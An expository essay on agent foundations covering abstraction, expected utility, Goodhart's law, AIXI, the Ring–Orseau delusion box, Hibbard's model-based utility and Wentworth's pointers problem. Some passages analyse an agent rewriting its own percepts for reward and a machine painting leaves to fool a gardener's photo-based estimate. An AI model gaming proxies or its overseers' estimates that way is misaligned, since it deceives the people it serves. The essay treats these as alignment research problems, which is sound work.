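# Abstraction as a bottleneck in formal theories of agency and values

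## Utility functions, world models and levels of description

Agent foundations is the field of research that seeks mathematical definitions of agents, goals, beliefs and optimisation. In its standard picture, which comes from decision theory, an ideal agent has a utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility. This picture does not specify what the outcomes contain. People care about trees, friends and diamonds, but physics describes the world as particles and fields, and nobody has a general method for writing "tree" as a function of particles. In this field, an abstraction is a higher-level variable or object that keeps some information about the lower level and drops the rest. John Wentworth, a researcher in the field, has argued since 2019 that the lack of a mathematical theory of abstraction is holding back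 formal theories of both values and agency.

### Agents and their models

The expected utility of an act, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and each weight is the probability that the act leads to that outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Suppose a woman leaving the house thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of rain. A dry walk with free hands is worth 10 to her, a soaking is worth 0, and a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, which is less than 8, so she takes it. She would leave it at home if the chance of rain were below 20 per cent.

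Her 30 per cent comes from a world model, an agent's internal probabilistic model of its environment. The variables and objects she uses to write that model are its ontology. Two people can explain the same thing using different ontologies. A modern doctor explains a fever by a virus, while a medieval doctor explained it by an imbalance of humours. Both could feel the fever on the patient's skin, so it is an observable, a variable whose value the agent can in principle perceive. The infection is a latent variable, which the modern doctor never observes directly but uses to explain the fever, the cough and the aching joints together.

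There is some reason to think that competent agents need a world model. *General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes an algorithm that recovers an approximate model from the agent's behaviour alone. But the theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state at every step and that the states are defined in advance. It therefore does not cover latent variables, or which ontology an agent would develop if it were not given one.

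The survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to introduce a further difficulty for real agents. Alexei plays a video game, interacting with it only through button presses and pixels, and he can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world she models and acts on, made of the same stuff as everything else and with no clean boundary separating her from it. The best-understood theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one fully detailed hypothesis about it and has to think in terms of high-level objects such as tables and chairs. According to the survey, ordinary probability theory has no very good account of how she should do this, since her models at different levels need translating into one another and may contradict each other.

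### Measuring what a description keeps

The entropy of a variable is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that a good questioner needs, on average, to find out its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because the outcome is rarely surprising.

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

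I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Umbrellas on the street carry information about whether it is raining, while last week's lottery numbers carry none, so their mutual information with the rain is zero.

Two variables can share information and yet have nothing left to tell about each other once a third is known. This is conditional independence:

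P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

Two neighbours' lawns tend to be wet on the same mornings. Someone who already knows whether it rained overnight learns nothing more about one lawn by looking at the other, provided the neighbours don't share a sprinkler.

### A box with 100 cells

A microstate is a complete description of a system at the lowest level of physics in use. For a box with 100 cells, each full or empty, a microstate is a list of which cells are full. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such lists, about 1.27 × 10³⁰, the same total that OpenStax's *Statistical Interpretation of Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives for 100 coin tosses. A utility function over microstates is in general a table with one entry for each. A machine filling in a billion entries a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish.

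If the owner of the box cares only about how many cells are full, the table shrinks to 101 entries, one for each count from 0 to 100. The count of 50 covers about 10²⁹ microstates, and the owner is indifferent among them. If each cell is full or empty with equal chance, independently of the others, the microstate has an entropy of 100 bits and the count has about 4.4. The higher-level description leaves out more than 95 per cent of the information, none of which affects the owner's utility.

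Which summary of the box is good depends on the owner's utility function. An owner who cared only about whether cell 17 is full would find the count nearly useless, since it carries less than a hundredth of a bit of information about any single cell.

With a gas, by contrast, physics determines which summary is useful. A cubic centimetre of gas under ordinary conditions holds about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ atoms, according to OpenStax, and Wentworth points out in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) that every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the atoms' velocities. After a short time, only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume are still useful for predicting the gas. That holds for a human observer and for a far cleverer one, whatever either of them wants. Wentworth hopes a general theory would find abstractions of this kind.

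*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019) gives a broad working description of abstraction as throwing away information while still being able to make reliable predictions about some aspects of a system. A street map of New York omits the potholes and water mains but can still be used to work out distances. "I'm going to play tennis" omits the racket, the court and the opponent, but a friend can still predict a fair amount from it. Most such abstractions have fuzzy edges, unlike those of pure mathematics. The description does not specify which information to keep, for which questions, or how to recognise the result in a system whose parts are not already labelled.

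### The bottleneck claim

In the same 2019 essay, Wentworth claimed that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to problems of abstraction, and that once someone solves those, "solutions to embedded agency problems will probably just drop out naturally". He offered this as an intuition and said he was not trying to prove it.

*The Plan* (2021), Wentworth's account of his research priorities, lists questions that he thinks are unanswered. Is a bacterium an agent, and if so, what does it want? What type of mathematical object are human values? If two agents have completely different world models, how can anyone tell whether one is trying to help the other? How can one carve a subsystem out of a larger system firmly enough to say that the larger one contains no agents? If people care about trees and cars rather than quantum fields, how does one write that down? His main point is that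 a single gap blocks so many of them. He describes the gap as the lack of a robust, general and legible way to measure high-level things, much as the study of heat once lacked a thermometer.

Wentworth wants to align AI systems with human values, and *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) presents abstraction as a robust bottleneck to that goal, meaning a subproblem that blocks many different routes to it. Somebody trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 could not have known which design would work, but ways of seeing the fields and charges inside the material would have helped with almost any of them. Wentworth reasons that a subproblem which blocks many of the routes he can think of probably also blocks the ones he has missed, including the one that people will eventually take.

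He names three cases from the theory of embedded agency, one of the routes he examines. Defining something that reliably copies itself, as a bacterium does, requires a definition of "copy" that tolerates a few misplaced atoms, and he guesses that finding this definition is about 80 per cent of the work. The pointers problem is to say what in the world corresponds to the latent variables a person cares about. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is stated.

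The claim is that definitions of values and of agents both have to pick out higher-level things in a physical system, and that no existing theory gives a general way to do that. Even if this is true, people might be able to build a capable agent before such a theory exists. Wentworth himself thinks that trained neural networks find natural ways of dividing up the world, but not in a form that people can read.

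The inference from many routes to one bottleneck has a weakness. "Abstraction" turns up in every question on the list, which might mean that a single piece of mathematics is missing or that one word covers several gaps. A reader of the 2025 update argued for something like the second view, objecting that Wentworth's theory lumps together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and general concepts, such as "tree". Wentworth's order of work is also open to dispute. Wentworth wants to first understand maps that do not contain themselves, and expects the rules for self-describing maps to follow. A commenter on the 2019 essay replied that self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is, in which case the simpler theory could end up describing the wrong objects. Neither objection refutes the claim, but both make it less likely that one theory would answer every question on the list.

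### Definitions that hold under pressure

A rough definition of "tree" is easy to give, and rough definitions are good enough for everyday use. In *Why Agent Foundations* (2022), Wentworth explains why he wants mathematical formulations that keep the meaning their users intended, however hard somebody optimises against them. He calls such a formulation a "True Name".

His example is a secure electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designers ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but correlation only measures linear relationships, and an adversary using subtler statistics still reads the secrets. For instance, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the radio leaks its square, the correlation is exactly zero because the positive and negative values cancel. Yet a listener can tell from the leak whether the signal was 0, and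 the mutual information is about 0.92 bits.

If the designers had required zero mutual information between the internal signal and the radio's output, the adversary could have learned nothing about the signal from the output, even with unlimited computing power. Zero mutual information means that P(x | y) = P(x) for every x and y, so observing the output y doesn't change the probability of any internal signal x. The guarantee covers only the variables in the formula, so an adversary might still learn about the signal from something else, such as the hum of the transformer.

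Wentworth grants that people sometimes get robust solutions without such a theory. Markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had models of either. But he worries about relying on luck, because a failed definition can look fine at first, and without the theory nobody can tell which parts of a working solution make it work.

### Goodhart's law and the 2ε bound

The failure of the correlation test is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. In a common example, which Wentworth retells, a Soviet factory with a quota for the number of nails makes tiny, useless ones. When the planners set the quota by weight instead, the factory makes lumps of steel.

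It is tempting to conclude that every imperfect proxy is doomed. In the 2023 plan Wentworth says that this is a mistake, because Goodhart's law concerns generalisation and not approximation. He states the bound behind the remark without a proof, but the proof is short. Let U be the true utility and V the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most ε on every available option. Let x* be the option that maximises U, and x′ the one that maximises V. Then

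U(x′) ≥ V(x′) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The first and last steps hold because U and V are close, and the middle step holds because x′ scores at least as well as x* on the proxy. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most 2ε, regardless of how strong the optimiser is. For example, if a sensor on the 100-cell box miscounts by at most one cell, maximising its reading gives a count at most two cells short of the true maximum.

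The argument depends entirely on the words "every available option". Suppose a cheaper sensor counts the first 50 cells and doubles the answer. On boxes filled at random it is right on average, with a typical error of about four cells, and an inspector who tested it on a million random boxes would probably be satisfied. But a worker who wants the highest reading for the least effort will fill the first 50 cells and leave the rest empty, so the sensor will read 100 when only 50 cells are full. Only two of the 1.27 × 10³⁰ microstates produce an error that large, and the worker's strategy produces one of them.

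When only the average error is bounded, optimising less can still provide some safety. *Embedded Agency* describes a method called quantilization, which starts from a distribution of options on which the proxy's average error is at most c, keeps the best-scoring fraction f, and chooses among those at random. The expected error is then at most c/f. With the cheap sensor and random boxes, choosing from the top half keeps the expected error under about 8 cells, and choosing from the top tenth keeps it under about 40. The guarantee weakens as the selection gets stricter, as one would expect if the large errors occur in rare options.

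Wentworth's slogan is slightly oversimplified, however. The same survey distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, the mildest of which is noise. A coach who picks players by height alone will get a somewhat worse team than the general trend predicts, even though the correlation between height and ability still holds. The 2ε bound limits this kind of loss only if the noise is bounded. Wentworth is worried about the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old correlation no longer exists. In the causal mechanism, somebody raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In the adversarial mechanism, another agent manipulates the proxy on purpose.

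The demand is severe for higher-level objects. A definition of "tree" that agrees with human judgement on every existing forest has passed only the inspector's test with random boxes, and an agent that optimises for trees will not limit itself to existing forests. Wentworth accepts that his programme would be in trouble if every possible definition broke down badly in some regime. He can point to mutual information as proof that some intuitive concepts have definitions that hold everywhere. But mutual information relates variables that have already been specified, whereas a definition of "tree" must first pick out the tree from among the particles.

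## What a utility function should take as its input

The expected utility of an act is a sum over outcomes, so it is undefined until someone chooses a set of outcomes. The set could contain the agent's own sensory inputs, complete physical states or histories of the world, or events the agent can think about, such as someone planting a tree. Each choice raises the problem of higher-level objects, though at a different point.

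### Outcomes in the representation theorems

The usual defence of utility functions is a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of another. The axioms require that a person can compare any two lotteries and that the comparisons never run in a circle. They also require that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good, and that mixing the same third lottery into both sides of a comparison never reverses it. If a person's preferences meet these conditions, a utility function represents them, and it is unique once its zero and unit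 are fixed.

The proof includes a method for measuring utility. For the woman deciding about her umbrella, we can set the utility of a dry walk with free hands at 10 and that of a soaking at 0. We then offer her a choice between a guaranteed walk with the umbrella and a lottery that gives the dry, free-handed walk with probability p and a soaking otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.8, the walk with the umbrella has a utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8. This method doesn't determine which outcomes she should list. The theorem would still apply if she separated walks with a red umbrella from walks with a black one, or described each walk by the position of every raindrop.

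Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities. According to Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the orthodox view, held by Savage and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, treats preference over acts with uncertain outcomes as fundamental. Savage models an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, so anyone who uses his theorem must first divide the world into states and outcomes.

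How we divide the world into outcomes affects who counts as rational. Suppose a trader prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana, and will pay a penny for each swap. She starts with an apple, makes three swaps, and ends with an apple and three pennies fewer. If the outcomes are the fruit and money she ends up with, her preferences are circular and no utility function represents them. But if an outcome is the whole sequence of trades, she may enjoy trading, and by the theorem a utility function can represent her preferences.

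### Percepts and rewards

One option is to define utility on what the agent perceives, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter published in 2000. At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI starts by considering all computable environments, with exponentially more weight on those with shorter programs. It then takes the actions with the highest expected total reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI is by definition the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and tasks, but neither AIXI nor the measure is computable.

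A utility function on rewards needs no theory of objects, because the agent reads the reward directly from its input. But it always assigns the same utility to two worlds that produce the same percepts. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) shows what follows when an agent can alter its own input, using a hypothetical "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's sensors. Part of each action acts on the environment, and the rest is a small program that rewrites the next observation before it reaches the agent.

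Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent gives probability p to the existence of the box, and that it expects an average reward r̄ if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Programming the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least p. Leaving the box alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world with no box. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

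p > 1 − p(1 − r̄), which is the same as p > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that earns a reward of 0.5 without the delusion box switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works, and one that earns 0.9 switches by the time it is about 91 per cent sure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to be as sure as it needs to be.

The paper reaches the same result for an agent whose goal is to observe a certain pattern, which feeds itself the shortest pattern that counts as success, and for an agent whose goal is to predict its inputs, which feeds itself a predictable sequence. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as its observations rule out possible environments. Constant use of the box would cut it off from the inner environment it seeks to learn about. Its utility function also takes only the history of actions and percepts as input, so functions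 of this kind do not always lead an agent to use the box. But if a designer wants an agent to grow trees and gives it such a function, rewriting the percepts will often be easier than planting trees.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) widen the range of goals AIXI can have by replacing the sum of rewards with any continuous function of the history of actions and percepts. A utility function is continuous if a long enough initial part of any history determines its utility to any desired precision. They show that continuity guarantees the existence of an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 for never pressing it. The agent should press the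 button eventually, but at every step it would get more utility by waiting one more step.

Even if a utility function takes histories as its input, the designer must decide which histories to include. Some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions after finitely many steps. If the designer treats this as the agent's death, the utility function has to cover histories that end. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time it ends the interaction and the agent gets no reward for that step. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to treat the missing predictions as ignorance, in which case a natural rule is to evaluate each policy by the worst continuation.

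None of this extends the agent's goals beyond its own actions and percepts. AIXI also stands outside its world, like Alexei with his video game. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously analyze the failures that people commonly attribute to AIXI as a model of an embedded agent.

### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, offers a reply to the delusion box based on how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He is consulting his model of the world, which he built from observations, rather than the observations themselves. His proposal is that an artificial agent should first infer a model q from its history h and then compute utility from the model's internal states z:

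u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

His first worked example has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that one time in a hundred the result is reversed. The agent observes s and v but never r, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It also has a delusion box that can overwrite what it observes.

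The agent can work out that r exists. Two true-or-false variables have only four joint values, but the pair it observes usually runs through a repeating cycle of seven steps, so at least one more variable must exist. Hibbard argues that the shortest model that fits the observations is very probably the true one. The designer specified the goal as guessing "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches r, a latent variable in the learned model.

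An agent that keeps watching guesses r correctly every time, because r is the previous value of s. If the agent blinds itself, its guess of r is right 99 per cent of the time two steps after its last look and 98.02 per cent of the time four steps after, and its accuracy falls towards 50 per cent. The agent's model predicts this loss of accuracy, so the agent does not use the box.

This is a good but narrow answer to Ring and Orseau. The agent has reason to keep observing because s is noisy, and Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also gives examples rather than a proof for a broad class of agents. The answer also requires the agent's model to be correct. Hibbard's 2013 note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a man who models a pistol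 as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

The larger gap is that Hibbard does not explain how an agent would match the designer's specifications to structures in its learned model. In the example this takes one line, because the model contains exactly one unobserved variable. For a realistic agent, Hibbard imagines a goal such as John Smith's health, which the designer specifies with text, photographs and recordings. He assumes that an algorithm matches these to the model, but it would have to find a man and his health among the internal states of a program that no human wrote. Hibbard says that the specifications are prior assumptions about the environment, and that the agent may fail if nothing in its model fits them.

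### Complete histories and the policy that maximises them

Another option is to ignore the agent's senses and define utility on the physical world. Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, calls a strong form of this view "reductive utility" in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On this view, an outcome is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and utility is a computable function of it. If a person values beauty, their utility function must then detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. Listing the utility of every configuration in a table instead would be infeasible, since even the box with 100 cells needed 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

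Suppose somebody had the table anyway, with complete histories as the outcomes. Learning that an agent maximises some function of this kind would reveal nothing about how it behaves. The proof takes a few lines. Let π be any policy at all, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π produces a history with a utility of 1 whatever the environment does, so its expected utility is 1 under any beliefs about the environment. No policy can score more than 1, so π maximises expected utility. If π chooses at random, the same argument works with U equal to 1 on histories where π had some chance of choosing each action.

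The argument still holds under Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition. This U can fail the condition, because an infinite history that follows π can be arbitrarily close to histories that eventually depart from π. But a designer can instead start with a utility of 1 and subtract 2⁻ᵗ for each step t at which the agent departs from π. The resulting function is continuous, and π still gets the maximum.

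A robot that twitches for ever is thus a perfect maximiser of expected utility. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point against a common argument that very capable AI agents will pursue goals. The argument relies on coherence theorems, which show that an agent that violates the axioms can end up worse off by its own standards. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs Shah's reply as follows: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that any observed history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

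Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards goals, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, commented on Grace's essay that people need an account of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility before they need a stronger argument that advanced AI will do so, because the behavioural definition fits everything. Ngo seems right about the mathematics. The proof above shows that Grace's claim about favoured outcomes has content only if some things are not allowed to count as outcomes.

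### Simplicity and coarser outcomes

A natural objection to the proof is that its U only restates the policy. Requiring the utility function to be short excludes most such functions. For example, an agent might make 20 yes-or-no decisions and receive one yes-or-no signal between each decision and the next. A policy specifies a decision for every possible string of signals so far, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 entries, or about a million. There are therefore 2^(2²⁰ − 1) policies. A utility function that fits into a thousand characters takes about 8,000 bits, and there are fewer than 2⁸⁰⁰¹ of those. With the agent's beliefs fixed and a rule for breaking ties, each utility function picks out one policy. Almost no policies maximise a short utility function, so we learn a great deal about an agent if we find that it does.

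The twitching robot still passes, because "twitch at every step" is short. Another problem is that length depends on the language. Lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them. This constant is harmless for many purposes. But "maximise the number of trees" is short in a language that has a word for trees, and a translator from that language into one about particles would have to define "tree". The constant then includes a definition that nobody knows how to write.

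The other way to restore content is to restrict the outcomes, as with the trader. If only the fruit and money she ends up with count, and she prefers more money to less, her three swaps are a mistake. Replacing histories with states of the world at a single moment isn't enough if those states are microstates. In classical mechanics, the complete state of a closed system at one time determines all its earlier states. The air in the market still carries a trace of every swap, so a function of the final microstate can depend on the whole history, and the proof still works if the system includes the agent and its surroundings. To rule out the trader's excuse, the outcomes have to leave out the positions of the air molecules.

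Final states also contain too little information to capture many human values, even when described at a higher level of abstraction. A runner may care whether she won a medal or bought it, although the medal on her wall looks the same either way. To capture this, her utility function needs to take as input histories that leave out most of the detail but keep the races.

Some people reply that the restriction follows from how agents arise. Evolution and AI training both reward later results, and an animal that spent its days walking in circles would starve. This is a good reason to expect many real agents to care about results. But stating which results they care about requires words such as "food" or "offspring", which are also higher-level variables. The requirement that an agent maximise expected utility has content only once such variables are chosen, and the axioms do not determine which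 ones to use.

### Utility on events

In the 1960s Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that needs no complete outcomes. Probability and utility both attach to propositions, or events, which the agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". The agent's own acts are propositions as well. If A and B exclude each other and at least one has some probability, then

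U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a gardener gives a probability of 0.2 to an oak growing by the gate and 0.3 to a birch growing there instead, and she values the oak at 10 and the birch at 5. Then "an oak or a birch" has a utility of (2 + 1.5)/0.5 = 7. She can also divide the oak case further. If oaks with a swing have a probability of 0.05 and a utility of 16, and oaks without one have 0.15 and 8, the average is (0.8 + 1.2)/0.2 = 10, the value she gave the oak. She can go on to divide the oaks by height, then by the number of leaves, and she never has to reach a last level. In fact, the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that any event can be divided further, so there is no last level.

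Demski argues for this approach from the agent's point of view. An agent infers both tables and quarks from experience, so there is no reason to treat quarks as more basic in a theory of its preferences. The agent evaluates only events, never whole worlds, and it needs to revise those evaluations as it learns. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

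He also shows that some preferences are easier to handle this way. Suppose that pressing a button on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that searches a complete history day by day for a press will run forever if there isn't one, so this utility is not a computable function of worlds. An agent that assigns probabilities to events can still calculate its expected utility. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never presses, 1/4 that it presses on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. After n days without a press, the probability that it ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). The expected utility falls from 0 at the start to about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two, so the agent can work out that it should press at once.

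A reviewer of the essay objects that this depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Suppose instead that somebody picks a program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate the program up to a given day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. The reviewer also doubts that agents need uncomputable utilities. Demski later conceded that he had set up a false dichotomy to illustrate separate points, and he credits Jeffrey with most of the insights. The case for evaluating events directly doesn't depend on the button example.

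Moving to events does not restore the content that the earlier proof removed. If "all my actions so far follow π" is one of the agent's propositions, the agent can value it at 1 and its negation at 0, and then any π is optimal again. The preferences don't even determine the agent's beliefs. Imagine a farmer who gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values rain at 1 and dry weather at −1, and a neighbour who gives rain 0.75 and values the two at 2/3 and −2. Both farmers value the situation as a whole at 0. More generally, if a farmer's utilities all lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, the substitutions

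P′(X) = P(X)·[1 + U(X)/2] and U′(X) = U(X)/[1 + U(X)/2]

leave P·U unchanged for every event X, so the averaging formula still holds. U′ rises whenever U does, so the ranking of events stays the same. Somebody who knew all of the farmer's preferences would still not know how likely he thinks rain is.

The review of Demski's essay calls the ontology problem real but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey–Bolker, because the theory does not specify the language the agent forms its propositions in. The theory also does not specify which events in the world the propositions are about. Suppose the gardener hands the job to a machine that watches the gate through a camera. One of its propositions, X, has been true whenever there was an oak by the gate, and the machine values X at 10. Nobody has held a photograph of an oak in front of the lens, and the machine has no proposition about photographs.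 X could therefore be about oaks or about images of oaks.

When the machine learns about photographs, it has to divide X into real oaks and pictures. Suppose it thinks pictures make up one part in a thousand of X. If it values pictures at 10, real oaks are also worth 10. If it values pictures at 0, real oaks are worth about 10.01. Both sets of values satisfy the averaging formula, and they agree on everything the machine could consider before it learned about photographs. The difference matters once the machine looks for the easiest way to make X true, since a photograph is easier to produce than an oak.

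## Values defined on things in a person's world model

The gardener in the oak example wants a living tree by her gate. Neither a photograph of an oak nor a false belief that one is growing there would satisfy her. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues from cases like hers that nobody can yet define what it would mean for a machine to learn a person's values.

### From a variable in the head to a tree in the garden

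People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which are latent variables in their world models. They also care about the real things, regardless of their estimates of them. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. The people who paid would not want a technician to remove the plaque at the last minute, even though they might never find out. Similarly, someone whose friend went missing ten years ago may hope that the friend is living happily, even if they never learn the truth.

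These two premises imply that a person's utility function takes the real tree as input, although only a variable in the person's head picks out which part of the world that is. The input can't be a complete microstate, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. It also can't be the person's own estimate, because then a convincing lie would be as good as the truth. The pointers problem is to find a map from such variables to the world, or to the variables of another model, and to say what makes the map correct. Wentworth chose the name because latent variables feel, from the inside, like pointers to real objects.

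Some readers of the essay rejected the premise about estimates. One suggested that he wants his friends to be happy, not just to look happy, because a false appearance would eventually break down and upset him. The plaque is a hard case for this view, since nobody discovers the truth about it. Readers who feel no loss there can consistently drop the premise, which mostly removes the problem for them, but few people seem to be in that position.

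### The formal set-up

Wentworth replaces the person with an ideal agent whose world model is a causal graph, a set of variables X joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

The "do" means that the agent sets the variable A rather than learning its value. Seeing a wet umbrella is evidence of rain, but pouring water over an umbrella is not. The expectation uses the agent's own probabilities, because u is defined only on the variables in its model. To avoid other difficulties, Wentworth also assumes that the agent is outside the world it models, like Alexei with his video game.

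An agent's world model can be much larger than anything the agent could evaluate. Programmers can store an infinite list in finite memory by keeping a rule that generates any entry on request, and a world model or a utility function can work the same way. Suppose u is a sum of terms f(Xᵢ), one for the happiness of each person in the world, and a choice affects only person 3. The agent can compare f(X₃) under each option without computing its total utility, which may depend on the happiness of people it has never thought about.

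The map from an agent's variables to the world can fail in several ways. A variable may have no counterpart in a better model, as with a ghost or a perpetual motion machine. The agent may never have computed the variable, and so have no estimate of a stranger's happiness for a helper to copy. The agent's data may not determine the variable's value. Even a perfect reasoner can't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video, and a smiling person may be miserable. The agent's model may also predict badly.

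A machine that tries to help a person by planning with that person's world model inherits the person's mistakes. But a better model may contain no variable that the person's utility function can take as input.

Wentworth grants that there is no solution for some variables. He is more hopeful about trees, because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree provides information about others. An alien with a very different model could use that regularity too.

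### Painting the tree or watering it

Suppose the gardener is travelling and has left a machine in charge of a tree. She thinks the tree is healthy with probability 0.6. Each week she receives a photo, in which a healthy tree looks green with probability 0.95 and a sick one with probability 0.2. The tree in the photo therefore looks green with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65. By Bayes' rule, she should believe the tree is healthy with probability 0.57/0.65 ≈ 0.877 if it looks green, and 0.03/0.35 ≈ 0.086 if it does not.

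The machine can paint the leaves, which guarantees a green photo, or water the roots, which raises the probability that the plant is healthy to 0.9. The gardener doesn't know that the machine can do either.

| Act | Probability of a green photo | Gardener's average estimate of health | Actual probability of health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Painting | 1.0 | 0.877 | 0.6 |
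| Watering | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.9 |

A machine that maximises the tree's health will water it, but a machine that maximises green photos will paint the leaves. A machine that maximises the gardener's estimate of the tree's health will also paint them, because painting gives an estimate of 0.877, while watering gives an expected estimate of 0.875 × 0.877 + 0.125 × 0.086 = 0.778.

One repair is to describe the acts to the gardener and let her rank them, which works only if she understands them. Once she knows about the paint, a green photo gives her no evidence, so her estimate stays at 0.6. Watering raises it to 0.9, so she chooses correctly. Wentworth says that, in general, the repair requires enough processing power to trace all the consequences of an act, a model accurate enough to get them right, and a place in the model for the act. A medieval gardener's model has no variable for editing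 the genes of soil bacteria, so her expected utility given that act is undefined.

Watching what she chooses does not reveal what she values either. In reply to a reader, Wentworth showed that one can average the latent variables out of any utility function. Writing o for what the agent observes, define

u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | o, do(A = a)]

An agent with utility u′ cares only about its observations and acts, and it makes the same choices as the original agent. In the gardener's case, u′ assigns 0.6 to a green photo after painting, 0.977 to a green photo after watering, and 0.36 to any other photo after watering. The average after watering is 0.875 × 0.977 + 0.125 × 0.36 = 0.9, as before. No test of the gardener's choices could show whether she cares about the tree or only about her photos and acts.

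The difference matters when the machine's world model is more accurate than hers. Suppose a fertiliser turns leaves green while rotting the roots, and she believes it works like water. A machine that has copied u′ from her will assign 0.977 to a green photo taken after fertilising. A machine that takes health as its input and uses its own model of the roots will not apply the fertiliser.

### "Healthy" as a function of cells and chemicals

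So far the machine's model has contained a variable for health. Now suppose it contains variables only for cells and chemicals, and predicts everything about the tree better than the gardener can. Somebody has to choose which function of those variables counts as "healthy".

One might look for a function that fits her probabilities. Among 100 trees that match her expectations exactly, 65 look green in their photos. She expects 60 of the 100 to be healthy, 57 of the green ones and 3 of the others. Any selection of 57 green trees and 3 others fits her beliefs about health and photos, and there are about 33 trillion such selections. She also expects healthy trees to bear fruit and survive the winter, and other beliefs like these will exclude most of the selections, as will a preference for simple functions.

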